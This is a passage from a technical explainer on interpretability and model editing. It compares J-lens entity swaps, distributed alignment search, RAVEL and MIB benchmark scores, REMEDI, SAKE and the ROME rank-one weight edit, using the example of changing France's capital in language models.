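When the prompt contains the word "France", a swap at every position acts partly on the model's representation of that word. A harder test uses a prompt that doesn't name the entity. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can answer "8". The word "spider" appears in Sonnet 4.5's J-lens readout at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped spider for ant, the top answer changed to "6".

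They built 50 such two-hop prompts, in which the answer depends on an unstated intermediate, and replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category. After the swap, the matching new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates cover all the intermediates together, so the number of hops isn't the only difference between them and the 42 of 48 result for countries.

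Swapping France for China might push the answer toward "Beijing" directly, without the model looking up anything about China, because the vector for "France" may contain a little of "Paris", just as the vector for "spider" may contain a little of "8". To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate or the final answer, starting at different depths, and recorded when each swap took effect. If the intermediate worked only through a trace of the answer inside it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. The comparison used only successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how the failed swaps went wrong.

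The arithmetic prompt gives a second reason to doubt the objection. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, while replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133. If the vector for 63 had simply pushed the model toward a fixed answer, the two answers would have been the same. The model evidently used 63 in the rest of its computation, which was different in each case.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises a subtler version of the objection. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model may represent a general Frenchness, which gives France when combined with "is a country" and Paris when combined with "is a capital". The model would then get both from one underlying direction, without a second lookup. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely for Claude because of the timing result. But when the reviewer, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried the two-hop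 test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris that really are related in this way.

Whether a single representation of "Frenchness" lies behind France, Paris, French and Europe matters a lot for whether the model reasons in two steps, but less for the entity swap. If there is one, replacing it with its Chinese counterpart still makes the model process the country as China for every question it answers using that representation. The entity swap would be in doubt if the France vector carried only "Paris". The language and continent prompts rule that out, at least for the Claude model, because swapping the same vector changed those answers too.

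### What removal spares and replacement changes

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-lens content by finding the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and deleting the activation's component along each, over a band of layers. Even when the band was wide, Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text. Its performance on two-hop reasoning fell almost to zero. The paper therefore lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not depend on this content.

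But completing "The capital of France is" looks like one-step recall. If the model doesn't need the J-lens content for that, why does swapping the content change the answer to "Beijing"?

The two results could both hold if the J-lens content is sufficient to set the answer but not necessary for it. Chughtai and colleagues give an additive account of recall, in which several mechanisms each add to the score of "Paris". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the J-lens component for France adds one point to "Paris" per unit, that the component for China does the same for "Beijing", and that everything else the model computes from the prompt adds 2 points to "Paris".

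| Edit | "Paris" / "Beijing" with 3 units of France | "Paris" / "Beijing" with 1 unit of France |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| France component removed | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| France and China swapped | 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Swapped at double strength | −1 / 6 | 1 / 2 |

Removal never changes the answer here, because nothing competes with the 2 points that are left. A swap brings in a competitor, so it changes the answer when the component is strong. When the component is weak, the swap fails and leaves "Beijing" in second place, and doubling the strength then succeeds. The researchers saw this pattern in the 192 trials. The table shows only that the findings are compatible, not that the model works this way.

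The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 63 items that imply a concept without naming it, such as a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The researchers prompted Sonnet 4.5 to name either the implied concept or something else of the same kind. When they deleted the concept's J-lens vector between layers 38 and 54, the model could still output "France". But when it was supposed to name another country, it mistakenly output "France" about five times as often. So in these layers the model needs the vector to avoid the word but not to produce it. Deleting the vector between layers 75 and 92 did make the model less likely to output "France", which fits the idea that the vector there represents the upcoming word.

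The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. On TriviaQA, where the model must answer trivia questions without a list of options, removal pushed Sonnet 4.5's score well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5. Recall therefore survives best when the answer is already on the page, as in a multiple-choice test. Recalling "Paris" for an open prompt is closer to TriviaQA in that respect, although capitals are much easier to recall than most trivia.

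The removal was also incomplete. It took out ten vectors per position, while the paper estimates that about 25 are typically active at once, and it left in place the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run. That exception keeps the experiment from deleting the answer itself, but it would protect "Paris" in the France prompt. A J-lens vector also only approximates the direction the model uses, and the reviewer points out that deleting an approximate direction removes only part of a concept. A swap tolerates the approximation better, because it only has to add enough of the China concept to outweigh France.

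A test of necessity would also have to remove the rest of the model's representation of France. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this for two-hop prompts. For each unstated intermediate, such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split the resulting vector into a J-lens part, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials over 90 prompts, about as often as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the J-lens coordinates at their original values, so the remainder had worked mainly by changing the J-lens part later in the computation.

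The J-lens part looks close to necessary when the model has to infer the country, and the collapse of two-hop reasoning when that part is removed supports this. When the prompt names the country, the evidence supports only the claim that the part is sufficient. It seems plausible that a fact as well practised as France's capital has a separate route, from the word "France" to "Paris", that bypasses these directions, and that a strong enough swap can override it.

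Another experiment suggests a further limit on the claim that the model treats France as China. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the answers to questions changed on essentially every trial, while the continuations hardly changed. A model under the France-to-China swap might likewise answer every question as though the country were China and still write French place names in the next paragraph. The country experiment scored single answers, so it wouldn't have detected this.

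### Other ways to replace a country

The J-lens gives one vector per token, so it has none for a country whose name takes several tokens, such as South Korea or Saudi Arabia. In the 192 trials, the researchers could choose countries that suited the method. For words with several tokens, they tried a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that stop just before a given word, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and corrected for how activations vary in general. Using the resulting vectors, they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change. Over 112 pairs, J-lens swaps succeeded much less often when the concept had several tokens, while template-lens swaps kept working. However, the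 template lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer in early layers, and a few words appear in its readings whether or not they are relevant.

Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognize. The 2025 study of sparse feature coactivation, mentioned earlier, grouped the features that are active together on prompts about each of ten countries in Gemma 2 9B. Switching off one country's group and amplifying another's moves the answers toward the second country, and groups for relations such as "capital" can be exchanged as well. This method doesn't need single-token names, but it does need a trained dictionary, which takes far more computation than an averaged Jacobian. In that study, most of the country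 groups appear from the first layer onward, possibly because the prompt contains the country's name. The J-lens gives no readable output that early.

The two methods may be approximating the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the early part of the middle band, the next MLP amplified the sparse features best aligned with a few J-lens vectors even more strongly than the J-lens vectors themselves. They take this as a sign that those features are closer to the directions the model uses.

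The most direct method is to replace the country before the first layer. For one-token names, swapping the input vector of "France" for that of "China" has the same effect as typing "China", so the entity swap is perfect by construction. This doesn't show where the model stores the country, but it gives a standard for judging the other edits. Gurnee and colleagues used a graded version, in which they fed the model mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied the proportions step by step.

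In the early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some proportion. With an even mixture, the model settled on one country for some prompts and on the other for the rest. If a swap inside the network behaves similarly, that would help explain why an edit that is slightly too weak returns the old answer rather than a blend of Paris and Beijing.

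### Trying the swap on open models

Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude, so it matters whether they work on models that anyone can download. Anthropic released the prompts it used and code for the lens. The most direct test of the France flips is *JLence*, which reimplements the method from its description and runs on a laptop.

*JLence* applies the France-to-China swap to three open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 9B. It makes the swap in layers 9 to 19 of the Qwen models and layers 14 to 29 of Gemma's 42. The swap changed the models' answers for the capital, language, continent and currency. In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" had a probability of 0.45 before the swap, and "Beijing" had 0.42 after it. The language changed from "French" (0.63) to "Mandarin" (0.64), the continent from "Europe" to "Asia" (0.96), and the currency from the euro to the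 renminbi. The changes were less complete in the smallest model, where "Chinese" reached only 0.39 for the language, though "Asia" reached 0.70, the same probability "Europe" had before the swap.

These are single prompts about one pair of countries, with probabilities before and after the swap, so they don't give a success rate to compare with 42 of 48. They show that the effect isn't limited to Claude or to very large models. They also cover the currency, which the three example prompts from the Claude experiment leave out. The swap also changed the answer for Germany on two of the three models, so it's unclear how specific the edit is to France.

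The claims about removal did not hold on Gemma 2 9B, where deleting the main J-lens directions cut multi-step reasoning scores by 35.6% and deleting the same number of random directions cut them by 31.8%. Swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the language of a passage, as in Claude, but also made it continue the passage in French. In models of this size, the directions seem to affect everything at once. The puzzle about recall may therefore arise only in larger models, which have somehow separated the routes.

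The reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. The team computed the lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens, since even ten texts work nearly as well as a thousand. The experiments in which Claude translates by way of English replicated well. Swapping an item the model had chosen for another had a weak but positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which the reviewer attributes to possible mistakes or to a weaker model. The reviewer reports no one-step test of France, so the closest check on country facts is the two-hop result, in which swapping the answer worked better. That result counts against the timing evidence on this model, but it doesn't show whether the language and the continent would change along with the capital.

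In an independent test on the 124-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at finding the model's own next token in every layer of the smaller model and in 22 of 23 layers of the larger. It was also worse at finding the tokens one to five places ahead. The next-token result is weak evidence about swaps, because the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues regard that as a strength, since a lens that predicts the output early hides the steps before it. The result for later tokens is more concerning, because the J-lens is designed to detect them. However, the test did not swap any countries, so whether GPT-2 would output "Beijing" after such an edit remains unknown.

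## Changing one attribute of an entity and leaving the others alone

An entity swap can copy too much and still succeed, but an attribute edit has to stop after one attribute.

Changing only one attribute is hard because models don't seem to represent a place's attributes separately. Chughtai and colleagues found one sign of this, an attention head that reads both currency and cities from a country's vector. Training probably encourages the overlap. Texts that mention Paris tend to mention France, French and Europe too, so a direction in the residual stream that helps predict one of them often helps predict the others. A city's country also determines its continent and, to a large extent, its language.

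### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark to measure how well a method can pull such attributes apart. It covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
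| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

The benchmark does not include countries among its entities, so it has no edit that gives France a new capital. The closest edit changes which country Paris is in.

Some prompts are meant to be completed with an attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Others come from Wikipedia and only mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Before testing a model, Huang and colleagues drop the entities and templates on which the model does badly. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, this left 800 cities and 90 city templates, and the model answered 97.1% of the resulting prompts correctly. A wrong answer after a patch is therefore almost always due to the patch.

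The test itself is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to a chosen part of a vector. Suppose a researcher believes that some part of the vector at "Paris" carries the continent. The test then has four steps:

1. Run "Tokyo is a large city" and save the vector at "Tokyo" after the chosen layer.
2. Run "Paris is in the continent of" up to the same layer, and replace the supposed continent part of the vector at "Paris" with the same part of Tokyo's vector.
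3. Let the remaining layers finish. The answer should now be "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "Paris is in the country of". The answer should still be "France".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute (here the continent) on which the model switches to Tokyo's value. The isolate score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the model keeps Paris's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. With the country as the only control, the possible results are:

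| What the patch does to Paris | Continent | Country | Cause | Isolate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Europe | France | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turns it into Tokyo | Asia | Japan | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes only the country | Europe | Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes only the continent | Asia | France | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A patch that has no effect and one that swaps the whole entity both score about 50%, so only a score clearly above 50% is evidence that a method separates one attribute from the others.

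The isolate score also ignores that some attributes depend on others. A patch meant to change Paris's country to Japan loses points if it also changes the continent to Asia, even though a city in Japan is in Asia. RAVEL measures whether a model's attributes can be separated, so someone who wanted an edit to produce a coherent new fact would have to reverse the grading of some of these answers.

### Distributed alignment search

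The researcher still has to find the part of the vector that carries the continent. Each residual-stream vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and there is no reason to expect that one of them stands for the continent. Distributed alignment search (DAS) assumes that the attribute lies along some set of directions, and it finds them by training:

1. Choose a layer and a token. Huang and colleagues always used the last token of the entity's name, and for cities they settled on layer 16 of 32.
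2. Start with k random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. They form the rows of a matrix W.
3. Run both prompts and replace Paris's components along these directions with Tokyo's.
4. Let the model finish, and compute the loss −log P(Asia), which is small when "Asia" is likely.
5. Adjust the directions slightly to reduce the loss, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Repeat with many other pairs of cities.

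The replacement in the third step is

h_new = h_Paris + Wᵀ(W h_Tokyo − W h_Paris)

Multiplying a vector by W gives its k components along the directions, and Wᵀ turns the difference back into a full-length vector. The original version of the method uses a full rotation matrix to turn the whole vector into new coordinates, swaps the first k of them, and then applies the inverse rotation. The result is the same, but learning only k directions takes less computation. Huang and colleagues tried values of k between 32 and 2,048.

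A small example shows why rotation helps. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with Paris at (2, 1) and Tokyo at (1, −2), and the model read the continent along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Paris's reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and Tokyo's is −1. To give Paris Tokyo's reading, the patch moves Paris by −3 along this direction, to (0.2, −1.4). This changes both numbers, but the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 before and after, so anything the model reads along that direction stays the same.

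If the model instead reads the country from the first number, the patch has damaged the country information, because it lowered that number from 2 to 0.2. The DAS loss depends only on the continent, so it would not penalize this damage.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a second loss for the other attributes. In this multi-task version, the same patch runs on prompts about the country, the language and so on, and the model has to keep its old answers:

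L = −log P(Asia) + average over the other attributes of −log P(old answer)

Suppose that after a patch, "Asia" has a probability of 0.8 on the continent prompt, but "France" has only 0.1 on the country prompt. The plain loss is 0.22, so training is nearly finished. If the country is the only other attribute, the multi-task loss is 0.22 + 2.30 = 2.52, and training continues until the directions disturb the country less.

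In the two-number example, the multi-task version would favor patching only the second number, which gives (2, −2) and keeps the country reading at 2. The continent reading becomes −0.4, which is closer to Tokyo's −1 than to Paris's 2 but still short of −1. Protecting the country weakens the continent edit, as also happens in the real results.

Both versions require choosing a layer and a token to work on. *HyperDAS* (2025) proposes a second network to automate this kind of analysis, and notes that searching every layer and token takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues limited the search to the last token of the name, but they acknowledge that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

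### Scores on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues compared DAS with several other ways to choose the part of the vector to replace. They tested each method on entities it had not seen in training, and separately on unseen templates. The scores are averages over all five entity types, in percent:

| Method | What it replaces | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
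| Principal components | Directions along which the vectors vary most | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that help a classifier predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | Directions that a classifier reads the attribute from | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask | A learned selection of the vector's individual numbers | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | The same, with the loss for other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
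| DAS | Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, with the loss for other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A patch that does nothing would score about 50%, and only the last few rows differ much from that. The averages also hide large differences between entity types. Multi-task DAS reached 73.4% on unseen cities but only 49.5% on unseen verbs.

The city results show what the extra loss buys and what it costs (unseen cities, in percent):

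| Target attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolate | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

Plain DAS usually changes Paris's country to the new one, but it also changes most of the city's other attributes, so its edit is closer to an entity swap than to an attribute edit. The multi-task version leaves the other attributes alone far more often, but it also changes the target less often. On unseen templates, its cause score for language was 20.0%, against 54.0% for plain DAS, so in most cases it left the other attributes unchanged because it hardly changed the language.

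Some attributes were harder to separate than others. When plain DAS changed a city's continent, it also changed the time zone in 62% of cases, which is unsurprising because many time zone names include the continent, as in Europe/Moscow. The extra loss mostly removed this link, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These pairs stayed entangled under all five methods that trained on labels, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model rather than in any one method. Language and continent could be separated. The result for country and language is discouraging for editing France's capital, because changing a city's country is the closest available test of that edit, and language is the attribute an editor would most want to leave unchanged.

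The layer at which the edit is made also matters. In the early layers, the country directions that multi-task DAS found did not carry over to unseen cities. The cause score was fairly high from layer 8, and the isolate score rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. Llama 2 7B apparently represents a city's attributes in more separate directions in later layers. An edit has to come after this separation but before the upper attention layers have read the answer.

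Methods that only read a vector, such as linear probes, can find an attribute in directions that the model doesn't use to answer questions about it. After layer 7, a linear classifier could name the continent of an unseen city with 96% accuracy. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the directions that such a classifier uses, the model's answer about the continent changed only 21% of the time. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the patch for cities was at layer 16.

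### Sparse autoencoders on newer models

The poor score for sparse autoencoders surprised anyone who hoped that each feature would correspond to a single concept, but it may partly reflect how the test was run. The autoencoder Huang and colleagues tested was small by later standards, with 16,384 features and 100,000 training sentences per entity type. It also reconstructs each vector imperfectly, so putting its output back into the model causes some damage even when no feature is changed. Finally, Huang and colleagues chose the features with a classifier, which may select the wrong ones, as the probe result shows.

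Later benchmarks dealt with the last problem by using the model's answers to learn which feature values to transfer. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a trained mask selects the values to transfer from Tokyo to Paris.

*MIB* used a learned mask too, along with large public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. The test covers three attributes of cities. Half the prompts ask about the attribute that the patch should change and half about another one, so a patch that does nothing again scores about 50%. These are the scores at each method's best layer, in percent:

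| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on individual numbers | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

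DAS scores highest in every column. The autoencoder features do no better overall than the vector's raw numbers, and for the country they do clearly worse on Gemma. Better autoencoders and a better way of choosing features were therefore not enough to make the method work well on this task. This is compatible with the success of the sparse feature coactivation study, because swapping whole countries doesn't require features that separate one attribute from the rest.

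Even DAS reaches only 64% to 67% for a city's country. *MIB* provides weak evidence that the newer models are easier to edit than Llama 2 7B, but the two benchmarks use different prompts, so comparing their scores directly would be misleading.

The approach itself may cause part of the shortfall. The interpretability paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that scoring by interchange intervention assumes that separate concepts use separate activations, which may not be true in real models. If country and language share directions in the model, no choice of directions can score 100%.

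### An edit from a sentence

DAS needs a second entity that already has the desired value, such as Tokyo for Asia. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, use a sentence instead. Their method, REMEDI, takes a description of the new attribute and converts it into a change to the entity's vector:

h_new = h_entity + W h_attribute + b

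To give France a new capital, a researcher would run the model on "The capital of France is Beijing" and average its vectors over the words that state the attribute to get h_attribute. REMEDI then uses a matrix W (unrelated to the W in DAS) and a vector b, both learned once from thousands of other facts, to convert h_attribute into a vector that the model can use at the word "France". Without this conversion, the model might not be able to use h_attribute at that position.

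Hernandez and colleagues trained W and b with a three-part loss. One part raises the probability of the new answer, and another lowers the probability of the old one. The third penalizes changes in what the model predicts for the words between the entity and the answer. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce "Beijing" after every word. The main difference from multi-task DAS is that no part of the loss protects the entity's other attributes.

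REMEDI was tested on GPT-J with CounterFact, a collection of invented facts compiled by Meng and colleagues, such as that the soccer player Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.2% of cases. Putting the new fact in front of the prompt instead achieved this in 80.2%. This is an easier standard than top-1 scoring, since the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one. Because REMEDI changes one entity's vector during one run, it left the answers about other entities unchanged.

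To test whether GPT-J still treated the entity as the same one, they had it complete prompts such as "London Bridge is" before and after the edit and compared the wording of the completions. They call this similarity "essence". For comparison, they also replaced the entity's name in the prompt with the name of another entity that already had the new attribute.

| Method | New answer beats the old one (%) | Essence |
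|---|---|---|
| New fact placed before the prompt | 80.2 | 40.5 |
| Entity's name replaced | 79.9 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 24.8 |
| Rank-one weight edit (Meng and colleagues) | 100.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI preserves much more of the entity than a replacement does, but less than a prompt does. The comparison favors the prompt because GPT-J ignored the new fact about a fifth of the time, and in those cases its description of the entity should stay the same.

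Editing one attribute of an entity can also change others. After an edit that made opera the field of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who was Swiss, GPT-J wrote that he was an opera composer, born in Venice, who had studied in Rome. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this output fits the association between opera and Italy. It is an error by Cohen and colleagues' standard, since a person's field doesn't determine where he was born. After another edit moved the Netherlands to Antarctica, GPT-J called the Netherlands the world's third-largest country by area, although a model of that size might have got the area wrong without the edit.

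Changing France's capital to Beijing might make the model's version of France more Chinese in other ways, for the same reason that Euler became Italian. REMEDI takes the new attribute from the model's own vectors, which also carry whatever the model associates with that attribute.

### Steering by distributions of prompts

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) changes the vector at the last token of the prompt, after the last layer, rather than the vector at "France".

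For each edit, they first have a language model write about 100 paraphrases of the prompt, plus some prompts whose answers should follow from the new fact. They run these through the model and collect the final vectors. Then they run them again with an instruction in front, telling the model not to mention Paris and to repeat a sentence that ends in "Beijing". This gives one cloud of vectors that lead to the old answer and one that leads to the new answer. SAKE moves the first cloud onto the second with a linear map,

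m(h) = Ah + b

where A and b come from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another at the least cost. If the vectors had only one number, the map would be

m(h) = μ_new + (σ_new / σ_old)(h − μ_old)

with μ for the average of each cloud and σ for its spread. The map shifts the average and rescales the spread. In thousands of dimensions, A also matches the correlations between the numbers. This matters for paraphrases. When Scialanga and colleagues only added the difference between the two averages, the edit carried over to reworded prompts 35% of the time in GPT-2 XL, and with the full map it did so 85% of the time.

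SAKE applies the map only when a new prompt lies within a threshold distance of the center of the training prompts, and otherwise leaves the model alone. This check is the main protection for other attributes. The model keeps its answer to "The currency of France is" if that prompt lies beyond the threshold, but if it lies within, SAKE applies a map made for capitals to a question about currency.

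The check is not very reliable. Scialanga and colleagues asked questions about the same subject but a different relation, and measured how often the old answer survived the edit:

| Method | GPT-2 XL (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one weight edit | 39.4 | 29.9 |
| Adding the difference between two prompts' activations | 50.7 | 59.4 |
| SAKE | 58.4 | 56.9 |

SAKE does better than the weight edit, but it still changes roughly four in ten answers that should have stayed the same. The SAKE paper reports that its method beats the others on every measure in this comparison, but the simpler steering method is slightly ahead on Llama 2 7B. It also reports inconsistencies in the dataset, which may account for some of the failures.

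SAKE's advantage is larger on questions whose answers should change. On two-step questions, such as one about the son of a newly installed president, SAKE gave the updated answer 50.0% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 44.3% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 38.6% and 27.5% for the weight edit. When a prompt cast doubt on the new fact, SAKE's edit survived in at least 92% of cases, and the weight edit in at most a third.

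The two-step results are limited because no layers come after the edit, so the model can't work out any consequences of the new capital. The training prompts have to contain those consequences already. Scialanga and colleagues say they can't easily include reversed questions, such as "Beijing is the capital of".

*The Anatomy of an Edit* criticizes SAKE for treating the residual stream as a single block and intervening only at the final layer. Like SAKE, its method fits a map between two sets of activations, but it first reduces them to 512 dimensions. It then edits the attention layers' output where it enters the residual stream, in a range of middle to late layers. The location and layers were chosen by measuring which parts of the network contribute to the edited answer. Spreading the edit over several layers gave more consistent results. The edit is closer than SAKE's to where Geva and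 colleagues saw attention heads extract attributes.

### Does the patched subspace carry the attribute?

DAS searches for directions that produce the right answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that these need not be the directions the model normally uses. Their argument concerns an MLP's hidden layer, the vector σ(W₁(h + a)), which the matrix W₂ converts into the MLP's output. This vector usually has many more dimensions than the residual-stream vector, so W₂ maps many of its directions to zero. A change along one of those directions affects nothing later in the network.

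Suppose one such direction, d, has the value 4 for Tokyo and −4 for Paris, but W₂ maps it to zero, so the rest of the model never uses it. Suppose another direction, e, would push the answer toward "Asia" if it were active, but has the value 0 for both cities. Patching along d alone therefore has no effect. Patching along e alone has no effect either, because it replaces 0 with 0.

Now patch along a direction halfway between them, v = (d + e)/√2. Tokyo's component along v is 4/√2 and Paris's is −4/√2. The patch adds the difference to Paris's vector:

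(8/√2) · v = 4d + 4e

The patch changes the value along d from −4 to 0, which has no effect, and the value along e from 0 to 4, which changes the answer to "Asia". In effect, it moves the difference between the cities from a direction that doesn't affect the model's output to one that the model doesn't normally use for this purpose. Makelov and colleagues call e a dormant pathway. The DAS loss depends only on the final answer, so training favors v.

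They also found this in real models. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence about John and Mary, DAS found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They found similar directions in factual recall. But when they searched the residual stream for position information, they found a direction that passed further tests of whether the model uses it. They conclude that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

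In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several developers of DAS and RAVEL, object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit them with moving the field forward.

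The dispute is partly about what it means for a pathway to be dormant. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe an MLP with two sets of directions that both carry the information and whose effects normally cancel out. The patch changes only one set, so the effects no longer cancel. Under this description, the patch changes something the model really represents. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true in general, because almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a network would have to contain such a perfectly balanced pair.

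The objection is weaker for RAVEL and *MIB* because their city experiments patch the residual stream. The isolate score and the tests on unseen cities also help, since a pathway that simply pushed the model toward "Asia" would probably disturb other answers or fail on new cities. But multi-task DAS also trains on the isolate score, and with up to 2,048 directions to adjust, it could construct a separation that the model doesn't make by itself. A high score shows that someone can change a city's continent without changing its country, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the model keeps the two apart when nobody intervenes.

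An unusual pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants the model to answer "Beijing". It is a more serious problem for weight edits, because researchers have used successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to the MLP's weights. A weight edit could therefore make the model answer that Beijing is the capital of France through a dormant pathway, in a layer that never stored Paris as the capital.

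## Writing a new capital into the weights

The best-known weight edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues designed it to test whether the middle-layer MLPs store facts, as causal tracing had suggested. It changes one matrix in one layer, and many later weight edits use variations of its formula.

### A key for France and a value for Beijing

ROME edits W₂, the second of the MLP's two matrices, written below as W. The matrix's input is k = σ(W₁(h + a)), and the MLP's output is Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. To change France's capital, they need a key that stands for France, a value that makes the model answer "Beijing", and a change to W that links the two.

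To get the key, k\*, they have the model write 50 random beginnings of two to ten tokens. They put "France" after each one, record k at the subject's last token in the chosen layer, and average the results. Averaging removes most of the influence of the preceding words, so the key represents France and contains nothing about capitals.

They find the value, v\*, by trial and error on activations. They overwrite the MLP's output at "France" with a trial vector z, let the rest of the model run, and adjust z to reduce

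L(z) = −log P(Beijing | "The capital of France is") + KL("France is a", with z and without z)

ROME averages the first term, which is small when "Beijing" is likely, over the random beginnings. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows if the model's predictions after "France is a" change, so it discourages changes to how the model describes France. No weight has changed yet, so the search for v\* is an activation edit. ROME then alters W so that the MLP outputs v\* without intervention whenever it receives France's key.

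The key represents only the country, so the MLP outputs something close to v\* even when the question is about the euro. The later layers must extract Beijing from v\* when the question is about the capital and ignore it otherwise. Multi-task DAS penalizes changes to the other attributes during training, but ROME penalizes changes only on the prompt "France is a", so its loss doesn't directly protect the language or the currency.

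### The change that disturbs the other keys least

Many matrices would turn k\* into v\*. ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for all other keys as little as possible.

Let K be a matrix with one column for each key already in the store, and V the matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at the point where the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² is smallest. If W changes by Δ, the error then grows by exactly ‖ΔK‖². The task is therefore to make ‖ΔK‖² as small as possible while meeting the constraint

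(W + Δ)k\* = v\*

The standard method for such problems introduces a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each number in the output. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

ΔKKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ

With C = KKᵀ, this becomes Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Putting this Δ into the constraint gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*), and the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

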